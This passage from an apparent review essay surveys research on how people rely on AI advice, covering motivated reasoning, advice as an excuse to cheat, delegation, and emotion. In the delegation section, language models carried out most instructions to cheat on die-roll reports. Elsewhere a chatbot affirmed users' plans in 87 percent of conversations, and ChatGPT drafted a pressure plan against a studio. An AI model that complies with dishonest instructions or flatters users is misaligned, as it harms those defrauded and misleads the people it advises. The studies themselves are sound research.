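When the AI agrees with her, her confidence rises by 32 points, from 60 to 92 percent. When it says B, she should switch to B and be 67 percent sure of it, 7 points more than she was of A. A more sceptical person, who starts with the same beliefs but thinks the AI is right only half the time, should rise to 75 percent after agreement. After disagreement, he should keep diagnosis A but fall to 50 percent. Their average confidence rises by about 24 points after agreement and falls by about 2 after disagreement, even though neither person is biased.

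The experiment produced much the same pattern. Participants who switched their diagnosis became slightly more confident (by 0.24 points), and those who kept theirs became slightly less confident (by 0.36). Taking longer over a disagreement is also sensible, since there is more to think about. The participants may still have had a confirmation bias, but these results do not show one.

Lay people in the experiment readily gave up their own diagnosis, with almost four in five doing so at least once. However, they had nothing at stake, because the patients were invented. The researchers also did not score any diagnosis as correct, so we can't tell whether switching made the answers better or worse. Agreement can do harm when the person and the AI are both wrong. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI's matching error reinforced pathologists' mistaken estimates.

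### Choosing an adviser, and trusting an article

People can often choose which chatbot to ask, and they might pick one that tends to agree with them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, November 2026) separated agreement with a person's decision from agreement with their reasons. The researchers measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare a work presentation. Three AI advisers answered each dilemma. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because being there shows care, and another recommended it because going would help the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying at home because looking after a friendship also means not overstretching oneself.

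Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision (40 percent of choices). The adviser that matched both their decision and their reasons received 31 percent, and the one that matched only their decision received 29 percent. Park and colleagues suggest that people may seek alternatives as well as confirmation from advice.

The percentages could also reflect a preference for agreement. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60 percent. If participants picked a recommendation they liked and then chose among the advisers who gave it, those two would have split their supporters, and the one opposing adviser could easily have come first even though most people preferred agreement. Park and colleagues also inferred each participant's preferred decision from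 the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some people may have chosen the "opposing" adviser because they agreed with it.

The participants then chose advisers for new tasks without seeing what the advisers would say. Their preferences moved by 12.9 percentage points towards the adviser that matched them in both ways and away from the one that matched only their reasons (p = 0.001), although they did not clearly favour any one adviser in these tasks. They chose to have no adviser in 12 percent of choices when the AI would only be consulted, and in 38 percent when it would act on their behalf.

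Wischnewski and Krämer (2022), in *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, tested whether people judge content they agree with differently when they think an AI wrote it. They recruited 477 people to read a short article for or against gender-neutral language in Germany. The byline named either a human journalist or a news algorithm, though people had written both articles. Readers rated from 1 to 7 how accurate, authentic and believable the article was. The analysis left out anyone without an opinion on the issue.

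Wischnewski and Krämer found that readers trusted an article more when they agreed with it, but that agreement made less difference when the byline named an AI. In their regression, agreement was associated with about 1.4 more points of trust under a human byline and about 0.7 under an AI byline. The gap shrank because the AI byline lowered trust in articles readers agreed with. The researchers had predicted a smaller gap for a different reason. They thought people see machines as impartial and would therefore give an AI a fairer hearing when they disagreed with it, but readers trusted articles they disagreed with equally under both bylines.

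This result is evidence against the idea that an algorithm's apparent neutrality makes claims that fit readers' beliefs more convincing. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had predicted a similar effect for prejudiced decisions. The evidence is limited because the study measured trust in one article on one topic, and readers did not have to act on what they read. The study also predates ChatGPT, and readers may think differently about AI writing now.

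### Which of these results could a prior belief explain?

A prior belief is enough to explain why the psychologists accepted matching recommendations and why the lay people became more confident when the AI agreed. It could also explain the hiring result and why some citizens dismissed El Amrani. Someone who expects minority applicants to be weaker, for example, will not be surprised by their low scores and has little reason to recheck them. These beliefs may be false and unfair, but a person can hold them without hoping they are true.

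Green and Chen's results on race are harder to explain in this way. Their baseline is the estimates of people who had not seen the score, so it already includes any belief that black defendants are riskier. Scores above the baseline also exceeded it by the same amount for both races, about 11 percentage points on average. If people had adjusted more for black defendants because they were less sure of those estimates, they should also have adjusted more when the score was lower, and in the first experiment they did not. The pattern could come from a belief about the score itself, such as that a high score is more likely to be right about a black defendant. Wishful thinking seems less likely, because participants earned money for accuracy and had no obvious reason to hope that a defendant was dangerous.

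The effect of the AI byline is also hard to explain. Readers' views on gender-neutral language explain why they found one article more believable than the other. A low opinion of AI journalism would explain lower trust in AI articles, but it should have affected welcome and unwelcome articles alike. Perhaps readers feel supported when a human journalist agrees with them but not when a machine does, though the study did not test this.

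The reversal among the civil servants is the result that looks most like motivated reasoning. They were less likely to follow a low score for a Moroccan-Dutch teacher, whether it came from an algorithm or from human experts. Their doubt about the algorithm could reflect an ordinary prior belief, since the benefits scandal had given them good reason for it, but the scandal gave them less reason to doubt the experts. They may have come to distrust official assessments of minorities in general, or they may have wanted to avoid discriminating or appearing to discriminate. If they wanted to avoid either, that motive did change which scores they accepted, and it made them more lenient towards the person the stereotype would have harmed.

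## Do people follow AI advice more when it gives them what they want?

Money is an easier motive to study than the wish to appear fair, because researchers can decide who gains, how much, and which answer earns it. Several experiments have offered people money for a particular choice and had an AI recommend that choice.

### Advice to lie about a die roll

In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. The researchers paid one in ten participants 50 pence for each point they reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average about 3.5, so a clearly higher average shows that some people lied.

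Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to lie. Other people had written half of these texts. GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, had generated the rest after training on the human ones. Some participants knew whether their adviser was a person or an AI, while others knew only that the two were equally likely. A control group received no advice. The results for those who did not know the source, and for the control group, were:

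| Advice | Mean report | Share who reported a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| To lie, from an AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| To lie, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| To be honest, from an AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| To be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| *Expected if everyone is honest* | *3.50* | *16.7%* |

Advice to lie raised the mean report by about 0.6 points, whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants who had to guess the source were right 49.9 percent of the time. Disclosing the source gave no protection against bad advice in this experiment, although many governments want AI systems to identify themselves. Among people who knew that an AI had encouraged them to lie, the mean report was 4.61.

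Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, so participants followed advice only when it paid. This difference is less certain than it appears from the averages, because honest advice could lower the mean report by only 0.48 points, while advice to lie could raise it by 2.02. The confidence interval for the AI's honest advice also includes a fall of 0.28 points, which would have removed more than half of the inflation in the control group's reports.

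Many liars reported less than the maximum of six. Even if all the extra sixes reported after the AI advised lying had come from people who rolled a one, the mean report would have been only about 4.29, lower than it was. Some participants evidently reported a low roll as a four or a five. This fits Kunda's view that people go only as far as they can justify, although they may just have wanted to avoid suspicion.

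### Advice as permission

Participants had seen their own die roll and the adviser had not, so trust in the adviser's knowledge can't explain why they followed the advice. Leib and colleagues argue that people break rules for profit more readily when they have a justification, and that advice can give them one.

The questionnaire answers support this account, but not strongly. Among participants who knew the source, those who had read advice to lie rated how justifiable it was to inflate a roll at 41 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who had read advice to be honest. The group advised to lie also thought inflating was more common and more acceptable. However, participants answered these questions after reporting their number, so some may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just done.

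The experiment also cannot show how much of the effect depended on the money. Everyone earned more for a higher number, so the advice to lie always matched their financial interest. A group that earned the same for every number would have shown whether people follow such advice when they have nothing to gain. The instructions introduced the advice with the words "To help you with your decision", so some participants may have thought they had permission to lie from the researchers rather than from the adviser.

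If an operator wrongly believes a welcome output, a colleague might change her mind by showing her the error. This kind of oversight may not work if she is using the output as permission, because she may already know about the error. Krafton's chief executive could have been in this position, since he seems to have believed that his company would owe the payment before ChatGPT drew up its plan to put pressure on the studio.

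### Sharing the blame with an AI

Advice that permits selfish behavior is more useful to people if it also protects them from blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied how 633 Americans punished people who had either kept 100 points for themselves or kept 60 and given 40 to a carbon-offset scheme. Participants could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishing each person, and each point they spent took three points from that person.

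Participants spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing a selfish person who had received no advice. This fell to 4.34 if an adviser had recommended the selfish choice and rose to 6.12 if the adviser had recommended the generous one. Selfish advice reduced the punishment by about 20 percent, and it made no difference whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Part of the reduction may have been a reward for following advice, because participants also punished people slightly more for being generous against an adviser's recommendation.

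People may use the same excuse when they judge themselves. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, asked 391 people to imagine that a self-driving Tesla had hit a pedestrian after its owner chose the "Assertive" driving mode. Participants who imagined being the owner rated the car as having more agency than did those who read about a stranger called Alex (3.9 versus 3.5 on a 7-point scale). They also judged themselves less harshly than the others judged Alex, but only by 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. The test of that difference appears to have treated each participant's two ratings of the accident as coming from two different people, so the difference is less certain than its reported significance suggests.

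The second study had 587 participants and a clearer result. Some of them imagined that they, or a stranger called Riley, had kept $8 of a $10 sum and given a partner $2. An AI system called Delphi, which gives moral verdicts, had called this split either ethical or unethical. On a scale from −50 to 50, where lower numbers meant harsher judgements, the average ratings were:

| Delphi's verdict on the split | Judging oneself | Judging Riley |
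|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants excused their own choice when the AI had approved of it. When it had not, they judged themselves more harshly than they judged Riley, which Dong and Bocian see as a sign that AI could also strengthen moral standards.

The ratings of Riley conflict with the punishment experiment. People were harsher on Riley, a stranger whose selfishness an AI had endorsed, but in the punishment experiment they were more lenient towards strangers who had followed selfish advice. I give more weight to the punishment experiment because its participants spent their own money to punish real people, while Dong and Bocian's participants only imagined what they had done. Dong and Bocian also didn't include a human adviser in any version of the story, so we cannot tell from their results whether AI makes a better excuse than a person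 does.

People who had actually reported a die roll accepted most of the responsibility. Leib and colleagues asked them to divide it on a scale from 0 (all mine) to 100 (all the adviser's). The average answer was 28 with an AI adviser and 27 with a human one.

### Leaving the details to the machine

An instruction can also be vague enough to let someone profit from cheating without asking for it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, had 597 people earn a few cents for each of ten die rolls, again with higher pay for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The others had a machine do the reporting, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

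- About 75 percent were honest when they had to specify which number to report for each possible roll.
- About 50 percent were honest when they trained the machine by choosing one of three sets of example data.
- Only 12 to 16 percent were honest when they set a goal on a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

A second study with 801 people produced almost the same figures.

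The lowest figure depends partly on the design of the dial. Only one of its seven settings asked for complete accuracy, so a person choosing at random would have picked it 14 percent of the time. But the main differences remained when Köbis and colleagues analysed the size of the numbers reported instead of the share of honest people. Vague instructions probably encourage cheating, even if the fall from 95 to about 15 percent exaggerates the effect.

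In the second study, participants could delegate or report the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more would delegate when the method was vaguer and gave them some deniability, but about half delegated whichever method they had. In a third study, people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating. They did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than human agents (p = 0.12). When the task was to declare income for tax, they intended machines to declare 82.9 percent of the income and human agents 85.0 percent, a small but significant difference.

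The human agents refused more often, carrying out roughly 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, compared with about 60 to 95 percent for four language models from 2023 and 2024. In another study, participants saw how several agents had reported past die rolls and chose one to work for them. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

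That last study comes closest to showing that people choose an AI because they like its outputs. In the others, participants gave their instructions before the machine had produced anything, so they had no output to accept or reject. Even so, an operator who sets a goal such as "maximize profit" without wanting to know how the machine will reach it may later have to review the work she asked for.

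### When a welcome answer makes no difference

Agreement from an AI does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked them to make a binding choice about how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and the rest decided without advice. The 572 participants included those who gave advice.

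The chatbot affirmed what the person planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. Participants also found the chatbot more trustworthy and more convincing. But they planned to give an average of £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was significant.

The evidence for no difference is stronger when comparing the chatbot with human advisers than when comparing it with no advice. A Bayesian analysis favoured "no difference" over a difference by about 5 to 1 in the first comparison, but by only 2.4 to 1 in the second. Talking to an agreeable chatbot could therefore still have a modest effect.

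This experiment might come out differently from the die roll for two reasons. Keeping a lottery prize breaks no rule, so participants may not have needed permission. The chatbot also did less to encourage keeping the money than its agreeable manner suggests. When it named a sum to donate, the average was £36.70, which is more than participants gave.

People can also avoid unwelcome advice by not looking at it. Momsen, Bachler and colleagues, in *Do people willfully ignore decision support?*, tested this with a knapsack problem, which involves finding the most valuable set of items that fits into a limited space. The participants, nearly all of them students, chose which of ten customer orders a machine should produce and earned up to €5.60 for a good selection. A free computer-generated aid recommended a selection, but participants had to click to see it.

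In the experiment, 85 percent of participants who could open the aid only after making a first choice did so (185 of 218), compared with 73 percent of those who could open it before choosing (148 of 203). If people avoid advice that might prove them wrong, the first figure should have been lower than the second. Some of those who could open the aid before choosing may have wanted to try the puzzle on their own, but nothing suggests that participants avoided the aid to protect their pride.

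A second experiment added another person, whose earnings depended on the participant's choice. One aid recommended a selection that would earn the participant €5.60 and the other person €0.40, and another recommended one that would earn them €3.20 each. In one condition, participants could see the generous recommendation but had to click to reveal the self-serving one. Of 119 people, 44 never clicked. They earned €2.31 on average, compared with €4.19 for those who did, and the other person received €1.94, compared with €0.99.

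Momsen and colleagues suggest that some participants left the aid closed to avoid being tempted, but there are simpler explanations. People who had already decided to be generous had no use for the self-serving aid, and those who didn't bother to click would have struggled to find the most profitable selection alone. When the researchers hid the generous recommendation instead, 74 of 150 people left it closed. If they were using ignorance as an excuse for selfishness, participants in this condition should have earned more than those who saw both recommendations, but they did not earn significantly more.

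### Wanting an AI to be in charge

Political goals are harder to assign at random than cash. Most of the research on them also examines whether people want an AI to make a decision at all, rather than whether they follow its advice. Cornil, Claudy and Calderon Urbina (2025), in *Algorithm Aversion is Motivated*, found that liberals were more willing to accept AI in policy-making when the policy leaned conservative, and conservatives were more willing when it leaned liberal. Each side also thought AI was more impartial in those cases. The pattern did not hold for every other kind of policy adviser.

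In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed about 2,500 Americans for *Ad Machina*. They told some respondents either that Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, or that Joe Biden had later reappointed him. Support for letting AI set interest rates was higher when respondents learned that a president from the opposing party had appointed Powell. The researchers estimate that coming to see Powell as the other side's appointee raised support by more than 45 percent.

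The researchers varied only what people read about Powell, so existing opinions of AI cannot explain the difference. But the respondents need not have reasoned badly, because someone who expects a political opponent to set the wrong interest rate has an ordinary reason to prefer almost any replacement. The impartiality ratings in Cornil and colleagues' research are more suggestive of motivated reasoning, since a voter's dislike of the current policy does not make an AI fairer. Even these ratings can be explained without motivated reasoning, because a voter who thinks a policy is biased may expect a neutral adviser to change it, and may see AI as neutral for that reason.

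Accepting an AI as a decision-maker is also different from accepting its output. A Republican with a large mortgage might say in a survey that she would rather have an AI set interest rates than a Federal Reserve chair appointed by a Democrat. At that point, the AI has not recommended anything. If it then recommends raising rates, her wish for cheaper borrowing will make her less inclined to accept the recommendation, whatever she thinks of the Federal Reserve. The surveys measure which decision-maker people expect to suit them, so they don't show how an operator would judge a particular answer.

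Not every political disagreement about AI involves motivated reasoning. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,193 people on algorithms for hiring and criminal justice. Liberals and conservatives both approved of algorithms that ignored demographic groups and condemned those that favoured privileged groups. Liberals rated algorithms that favoured historically marginalised groups as highly as the neutral ones, while conservatives rated them as badly as those that favoured privileged groups. The two sides could disagree about whether such an algorithm is fair even if they agreed about what it does.

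*Artificial (Partisan) Intelligence?* is closer to the operator's situation because it concerns whether people use an AI system. It reports that people were less likely to use a system when they thought its developers' politics differed from their own. Beliefs about the system's accuracy did not explain this, and the researchers concluded that people were favouring their own group. In Zhang and Rand's experiment, by contrast, Democrats seemed to discount Republican advice because they sincerely thought it was worse. Ruling out beliefs about accuracy makes a motive such as group favouritism more plausible, but does not prove it.

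### Reading the evidence about AI

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) tested whether people's attitudes to AI distort how they read evidence about how well it works. In two preregistered studies, 1,692 and 2,464 German adults saw small tables of results and said which of two options had performed better.

One table compared two ways of handling parking permit applications. The first had 348 satisfied applicants and 98 dissatisfied ones (78 percent satisfied). The second had 202 satisfied and 41 dissatisfied (83 percent), so its satisfaction rate was higher even though it had fewer satisfied applicants. Some participants were told that one row described clerks and the other an AI system, with the order varied. Others saw the same numbers labelled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", which showed how well people compared the rates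 when AI was not involved.

With the neutral labels, people's attitudes to AI did not affect how often they answered correctly. When the labels mentioned AI, people whose attitudes strongly matched the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to give it than people who saw neutral labels, and those whose attitudes strongly opposed it were over 20 points less likely. The results were similar for a table on the safety of self-driving cars. With a table on predicting reoffending, people made more mistakes when the numbers were unwelcome but did not do significantly better when they were welcome.

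Opinions about whether the government should regulate AI more strictly had a weaker and less consistent effect. They made no significant difference for parking permits, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution about the result for cars. For predictions of reoffending, people whose views on regulation opposed the correct answer were up to 15 points less likely to give it.

Hemesath and Tepe call these results motivated reasoning, but prior beliefs could explain much of them. Their measure of attitudes combines feelings about AI, such as finding it sinister, with beliefs about it, such as expecting it to make errors. Participants also found the tables difficult. They chose the correct answer only 52 percent of the time for parking permits, when guessing would give 50 percent, 61 percent for reoffending and 66 percent for cars. A person who can't work out which row is better may rely on what she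 already believes about clerks and computers, regardless of which she wants to perform better.

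## Do anger, fear and mood change how much people rely on AI?

An operator's mood, unlike her wishes, could affect how much she relies on every output she sees. For example, a radiologist's anger after a quarrel at home could change how much she trusts her software. Psychologists have two main explanations for such effects, which lead to the same prediction about anger but different predictions about fear.

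### What the theories predict

One explanation is that people treat their mood as information. When they judge something, they assume it caused whatever they are feeling. In the 1980s, Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore found that the mood people were in because of the day's weather affected how satisfied they said they were with their lives. The angry radiologist could make the same mistake by taking her irritation as a sign that something is wrong with the software.

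The other explanation is that emotions differ in how certain they make people feel. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner argued in 2001 that although anger and fear are both unpleasant, angry people tend to feel certain and in control, while frightened people tend to feel uncertain and unable to control events. If so, an angry operator would be more likely to keep her own answer, and a frightened one would be more willing to accept someone else's. Happy people also tend to feel certain, so they would take less advice too.

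| Feeling | If people treat mood as information | If the feeling changes how certain they are |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | Less reliance | Less reliance |
| Fear | Less reliance | More reliance |
| Happiness | More reliance | Less reliance |

An experiment can therefore separate the two explanations by studying fear or happiness, but not anger. The prediction about anger also holds only if the operator already has her own answer. Lerner and Keltner found that angry people were more optimistic about risks than fearful people, so an angry operator who has not yet formed a view may underestimate the chance that the AI is wrong and approve its output without checking.

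Neither explanation was developed for machines. In 2005 Jennifer Dunn and Maurice Schweitzer found that anger and gratitude, which other people usually cause, changed how much participants trusted other people, while guilt and pride, which usually come from one's own actions, did not. If a feeling affects only how people judge things that resemble its usual cause, anger will change reliance on an AI only when the operator treats the AI somewhat like a person. Operators seem more likely to treat a chatbot that way than a baggage scanner.

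### Anger and gratitude towards human advisers

The best-known experiments on emotion and advice involved human advisers. In *Blinded by Anger or Feeling the Love* (2008), Gino and Schweitzer asked 109 students to guess the weights of three people from photographs. Each student then watched a film clip, less than four minutes long, of a man being treated unfairly, a man receiving an unexpected favour from his coworkers, or fish on the Great Barrier Reef. Those who saw either of the first two clips wrote about how they would feel in the man's place. All the students then guessed the weights again after seeing estimates that supposedly came from another participant and were within 10 pounds of the true weights.

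The mean weight of advice was 0.17 in the angry group, 0.27 in the neutral group and 0.55 in the grateful group. Because the advice was good, the grateful students were the most accurate, with an average error of 13.6 pounds compared with 19.4 for the angry students. Gino and Schweitzer point out that the same openness would have hurt their accuracy if the advice had been bad.

A second experiment with 107 people produced almost the same weights and also measured trust in the adviser, with questions such as whether the adviser, a stranger, would repay a $40 loan. Trust averaged 2.4 out of 7 in the angry group, 2.8 in the neutral group and 4.7 in the grateful group. The grateful group's average was about 2.5 standard deviations above the neutral group's. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 99 percent of the grateful participants trusted the adviser more than the average neutral participant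 did. That is a very large effect for a short film clip and a few minutes of writing, so it matters whether anyone can check the data.

### Can anyone check the data?

Francesca Gino, the first author, later became a professor at Harvard Business School. An internal investigation there found that her research on lying and cheating was based on falsified data (Carapezza, 2025, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*). Harvard asked for four papers to be retracted in 2023 and revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies wrongdoing and sued the university. In November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one claim.

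The advice experiments are not among the disputed papers. According to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026), in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*, those papers appeared in 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020. The disputed 2012 paper is about signing honesty declarations, not advice. So Harvard's findings do not apply to the 2008 paper.

However, nobody seems able to confirm the 2008 results from the original records. Six of Gino's co-authors, including Schweitzer, set up a website called Many Co-Authors to record who had collected and kept the data for each of her papers. Schweitzer reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for both experiments, that he never had access to the raw data, and that he does not have what he would need to reproduce the results. The project does not vet the answers it publishes. Researchers often lose data from papers this old,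 so the missing data are not evidence of misconduct, but without them the case for the effect depends on whether other researchers also find the effect.

Kalker (2020), in *Influence of Emotions on Advice Taking and Emotional Intelligence as Potential Moderator*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tried to. The 151 people in the analysis came from Mechanical Turk. They guessed weights from photographs, wrote about a memory instead of watching a film, and guessed again after receiving advice. The effect almost disappeared:

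| Mean weight of advice | Anger | Neutral | Gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gino and Schweitzer, students | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Gino and Schweitzer, second experiment | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Kalker, online participants | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The neutral condition in the thesis failed, because people in it felt about as grateful as they felt neutral. But the anger and gratitude conditions worked. People who wrote about an angry memory rated their anger at 5.0 and their gratitude at 1.6, and those who wrote about a grateful one rated their gratitude at 6.4 and their anger at 1.0. The comparison between these two conditions is therefore still fair. The gap between them was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.04 to 0.10, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations. The original experiments found gaps of 0.38 and 0.34, far outside this range.

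Kalker also recalculated the results with a formula that, unlike the usual one in this research, distinguishes moving towards the advice from moving away from it. The gap grew to 0.06 but was still not significant. The thesis gives good reason to doubt that the effect is nearly as large as the 2008 figures, even when the adviser is human. But it is one thesis with a different way of inducing emotions, so it does not rule out the original effect. Kalker cites a 2014 paper by De Hooge and colleagues as further evidence that unrelated emotions influence advice taking.

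### Anxiety and bad advice

The claim about anxiety is more worrying for oversight. *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012) reported eight experiments in which anxious people were more likely than people in a neutral state to seek advice and rely on it. Other unpleasant emotions did not have this effect. Anxiety lowered people's self-confidence, which accounted for the extra reliance. These results support the certainty explanation over the mood-as-information explanation, which predicts that anxious people will trust an adviser less.

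Anxious participants in Gino and colleagues' research also failed to distinguish good advice from bad, or advisers with a conflict of interest from those without one. In an operator, this would be a more serious problem than general distrust. Someone who discounts all outputs equally rejects some good ones but also some bad ones, whereas an anxious operator who responded like these participants would accept more of both while being less able to tell them apart.

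The data behind these results have the same problem. On Many Co-Authors, both of Gino's co-authors said that she was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments and that they did not know whether she was for the other three. Neither has the data to reproduce any of the eight. Two of those three are among the experiments that tested whether anxious people can recognise bad advice. The finding needs an independent replication, and a test with advice from a machine, before anyone designs a review process around it.

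A recent Chinese study, *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026), did compare AI with human advice, but it looked at a different kind of anxiety. Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to worry about rejection by people one is close to. In the first experiment, 196 people guessed a stranger's weight and then received advice from either a person or an AI. Those with more attachment anxiety relied more on the AI's advice, but no more on the human advice. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, where they used a prompt to make 248 people feel anxious or secure about relationships.

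Shu and colleagues suggest that AI appeals to such people because it offers support without the risk of rejection. Their results don't fit the 2012 explanation well, since a person who has lost confidence in her own guess should lean more on any adviser. The second experiment comes closest to showing that a temporary state of mind can change reliance on AI. But the prompt brought up thoughts about relationships as well as a feeling, and each of the six combinations of prompt and adviser type had only about 40 people.

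### Mood and the baggage scanner

Research on mood and automation began before current AI. In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) showed participants video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood. Participants then searched X-ray images, as airport security screeners do, with the help of a fictitious automated system. Merritt measured how much they trusted, liked and relied on the system at five points during the task.

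In Merritt's study, happier participants trusted and liked the automated system more throughout the task. Early on, only liking significantly predicted how much they relied on it. Later, trust predicted reliance. Participants' beliefs about the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point. Merritt concluded that decisions to rely on automation may be less rational than researchers had assumed.

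The evidence that mood affects reliance is weaker than the evidence that it affects trust. The clips were an experimental treatment, so they could change mood and, through it, trust and liking. Mood could plausibly affect reliance by changing how much people like the system, but the experiment didn't manipulate liking directly, so its link to reliance is only a correlation. People who liked the system may have differed in other ways that made them rely on it.

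Fifteen years later, Merritt supervised a dissertation that tested a wider range of feelings on the same kind of task. *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026) measured happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear in people using an X-ray screening aid. None of these emotions had a significant relationship with trust in the aid or reliance on it. Propensity to trust, a stable trait, strongly predicted initial trust. A supervisor would apparently learn more about which screeners will trust a new system from a personality questionnaire than from asking about their mood.

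The result contradicts both explanations, since each predicts an effect of anger and an effect of fear. It also fails to repeat Merritt's finding about happiness and trust. But a null result is only informative about emotions that participants really felt, and Shirase reports success in inducing "certain emotional states", which suggests that others did not take hold. The size of the groups matters too. The standard formula for planning experiments gives these rough figures for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups:

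- About 50 people per group for an effect as large as the one Gino and Schweitzer reported for anger (0.58 standard deviations).
- About 400 people per group for a small effect (0.2 standard deviations).

A study with five emotions and a neutral group would need about 2,400 participants to detect small effects reliably. Dissertation studies rarely have that many, so Shirase's result is better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

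These studies do not yet show that incidental emotion changes how much people rely on AI. The large effects came from experiments with human advisers and did not replicate in the one direct attempt. With machines, a good mood raised trust in one experiment, and five emotions had no detectable effect in another. A small effect is still possible, and stronger feelings could have a large one. A film clip about someone else's bad day produces much weaker emotion than the grief and anger of an intelligence officer in wartime.

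### Feelings about the AI itself

Gino and Schweitzer expected integral emotions, which come from the decision or the adviser, to have more influence than incidental ones. This is reasonable, because a person cannot dismiss an integral emotion as unrelated to the decision. But the influence of integral emotions is much harder to test. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, a 2025 paper on automated driving, describes emotions as quick signals that influence whether people rely on automation or avoid it. A passenger who becomes anxious because the car brakes late also has good reason to trust it less, so a study would have to separate the effect of the anxiety from the effect of the late braking.

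In a thesis by Drzakowski, 253 undergraduates looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage and could choose to use an automatic screener. Those who felt more positive about the screener used it more, but they also did more to monitor it for errors. This result doesn't support the idea that liking a machine stops people from checking it, though the extra monitoring may only reflect that people who never switched the screener on had nothing to monitor.

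Regret may also affect how much people rely on AI. Economists have argued since the 1980s that people make choices partly to avoid later regret. If following a bad AI recommendation feels worse than following a bad human one, people might avoid AI advice for that reason alone. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska asked 212 people to imagine buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares. In each story, an AI or a human expert gave advice, the buyer either followed or rejected it, and things turned out badly.

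The researchers predicted that people would feel more regret after following a human expert's bad advice and more disappointment after following an AI's, but they found neither difference. Participants were more willing overall to use the human expert again, but bad advice did not reduce their willingness to reuse the AI any more than it did for the human. By far the largest difference was that people who had rejected good advice were much more willing to use the source again than people who had followed bad advice.

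That difference can be explained without regret. The advice participants rejected had always turned out to be right and the advice they followed wrong, so they had an obvious reason to prefer the source that had been right. Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge this, and also report that their questions about regret and disappointment measured both emotions unreliably, so the study could have missed a real difference between AI and human advisers.

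### Fear of blame

An operator may also fear what will happen to her if she gets the decision wrong. This fear can change which outputs she accepts without changing what she believes. Suppose an AI marks a possible tumour on a scan, and the radiologist thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that it is real. Calling back a healthy patient causes her 1 unit of trouble. Missing a tumour normally causes her 10, but missing one that the AI had marked causes her 30, because the hospital's records will show that she overruled it. Her expected trouble from dismissing the mark is therefore 1.5 units instead of 0.5. The expected trouble from calling the patient back is only 0.95, so she has reason to accept the mark even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

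expected cost of calling the patient back = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

expected cost of dismissing the mark, if nobody records it = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

expected cost of dismissing the mark, if the hospital records it = 0.05 × 30 = 1.5

She would dismiss the AI's mark if there were no record of it, but she calls the patient back when there is one, even though her opinion of the scan is the same. Researchers who counted only her decisions would conclude that she trusted the AI, when she called the patient back to protect herself.

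Whether fear increases or decreases reliance on the AI depends on which mistake attracts blame. If the hospital disciplined radiologists for following bad recommendations, the same fear would make the radiologist in the example reject more of the AI's recommendations. In the example, fear also doesn't help her catch tumours that the AI fails to mark. When she agrees with an AI that has found nothing, there is no override on record to be used against her, so fear gives her no extra reason to look again. The tumours the AI missed would go undetected, and its false alarms would lead to unnecessary tests.

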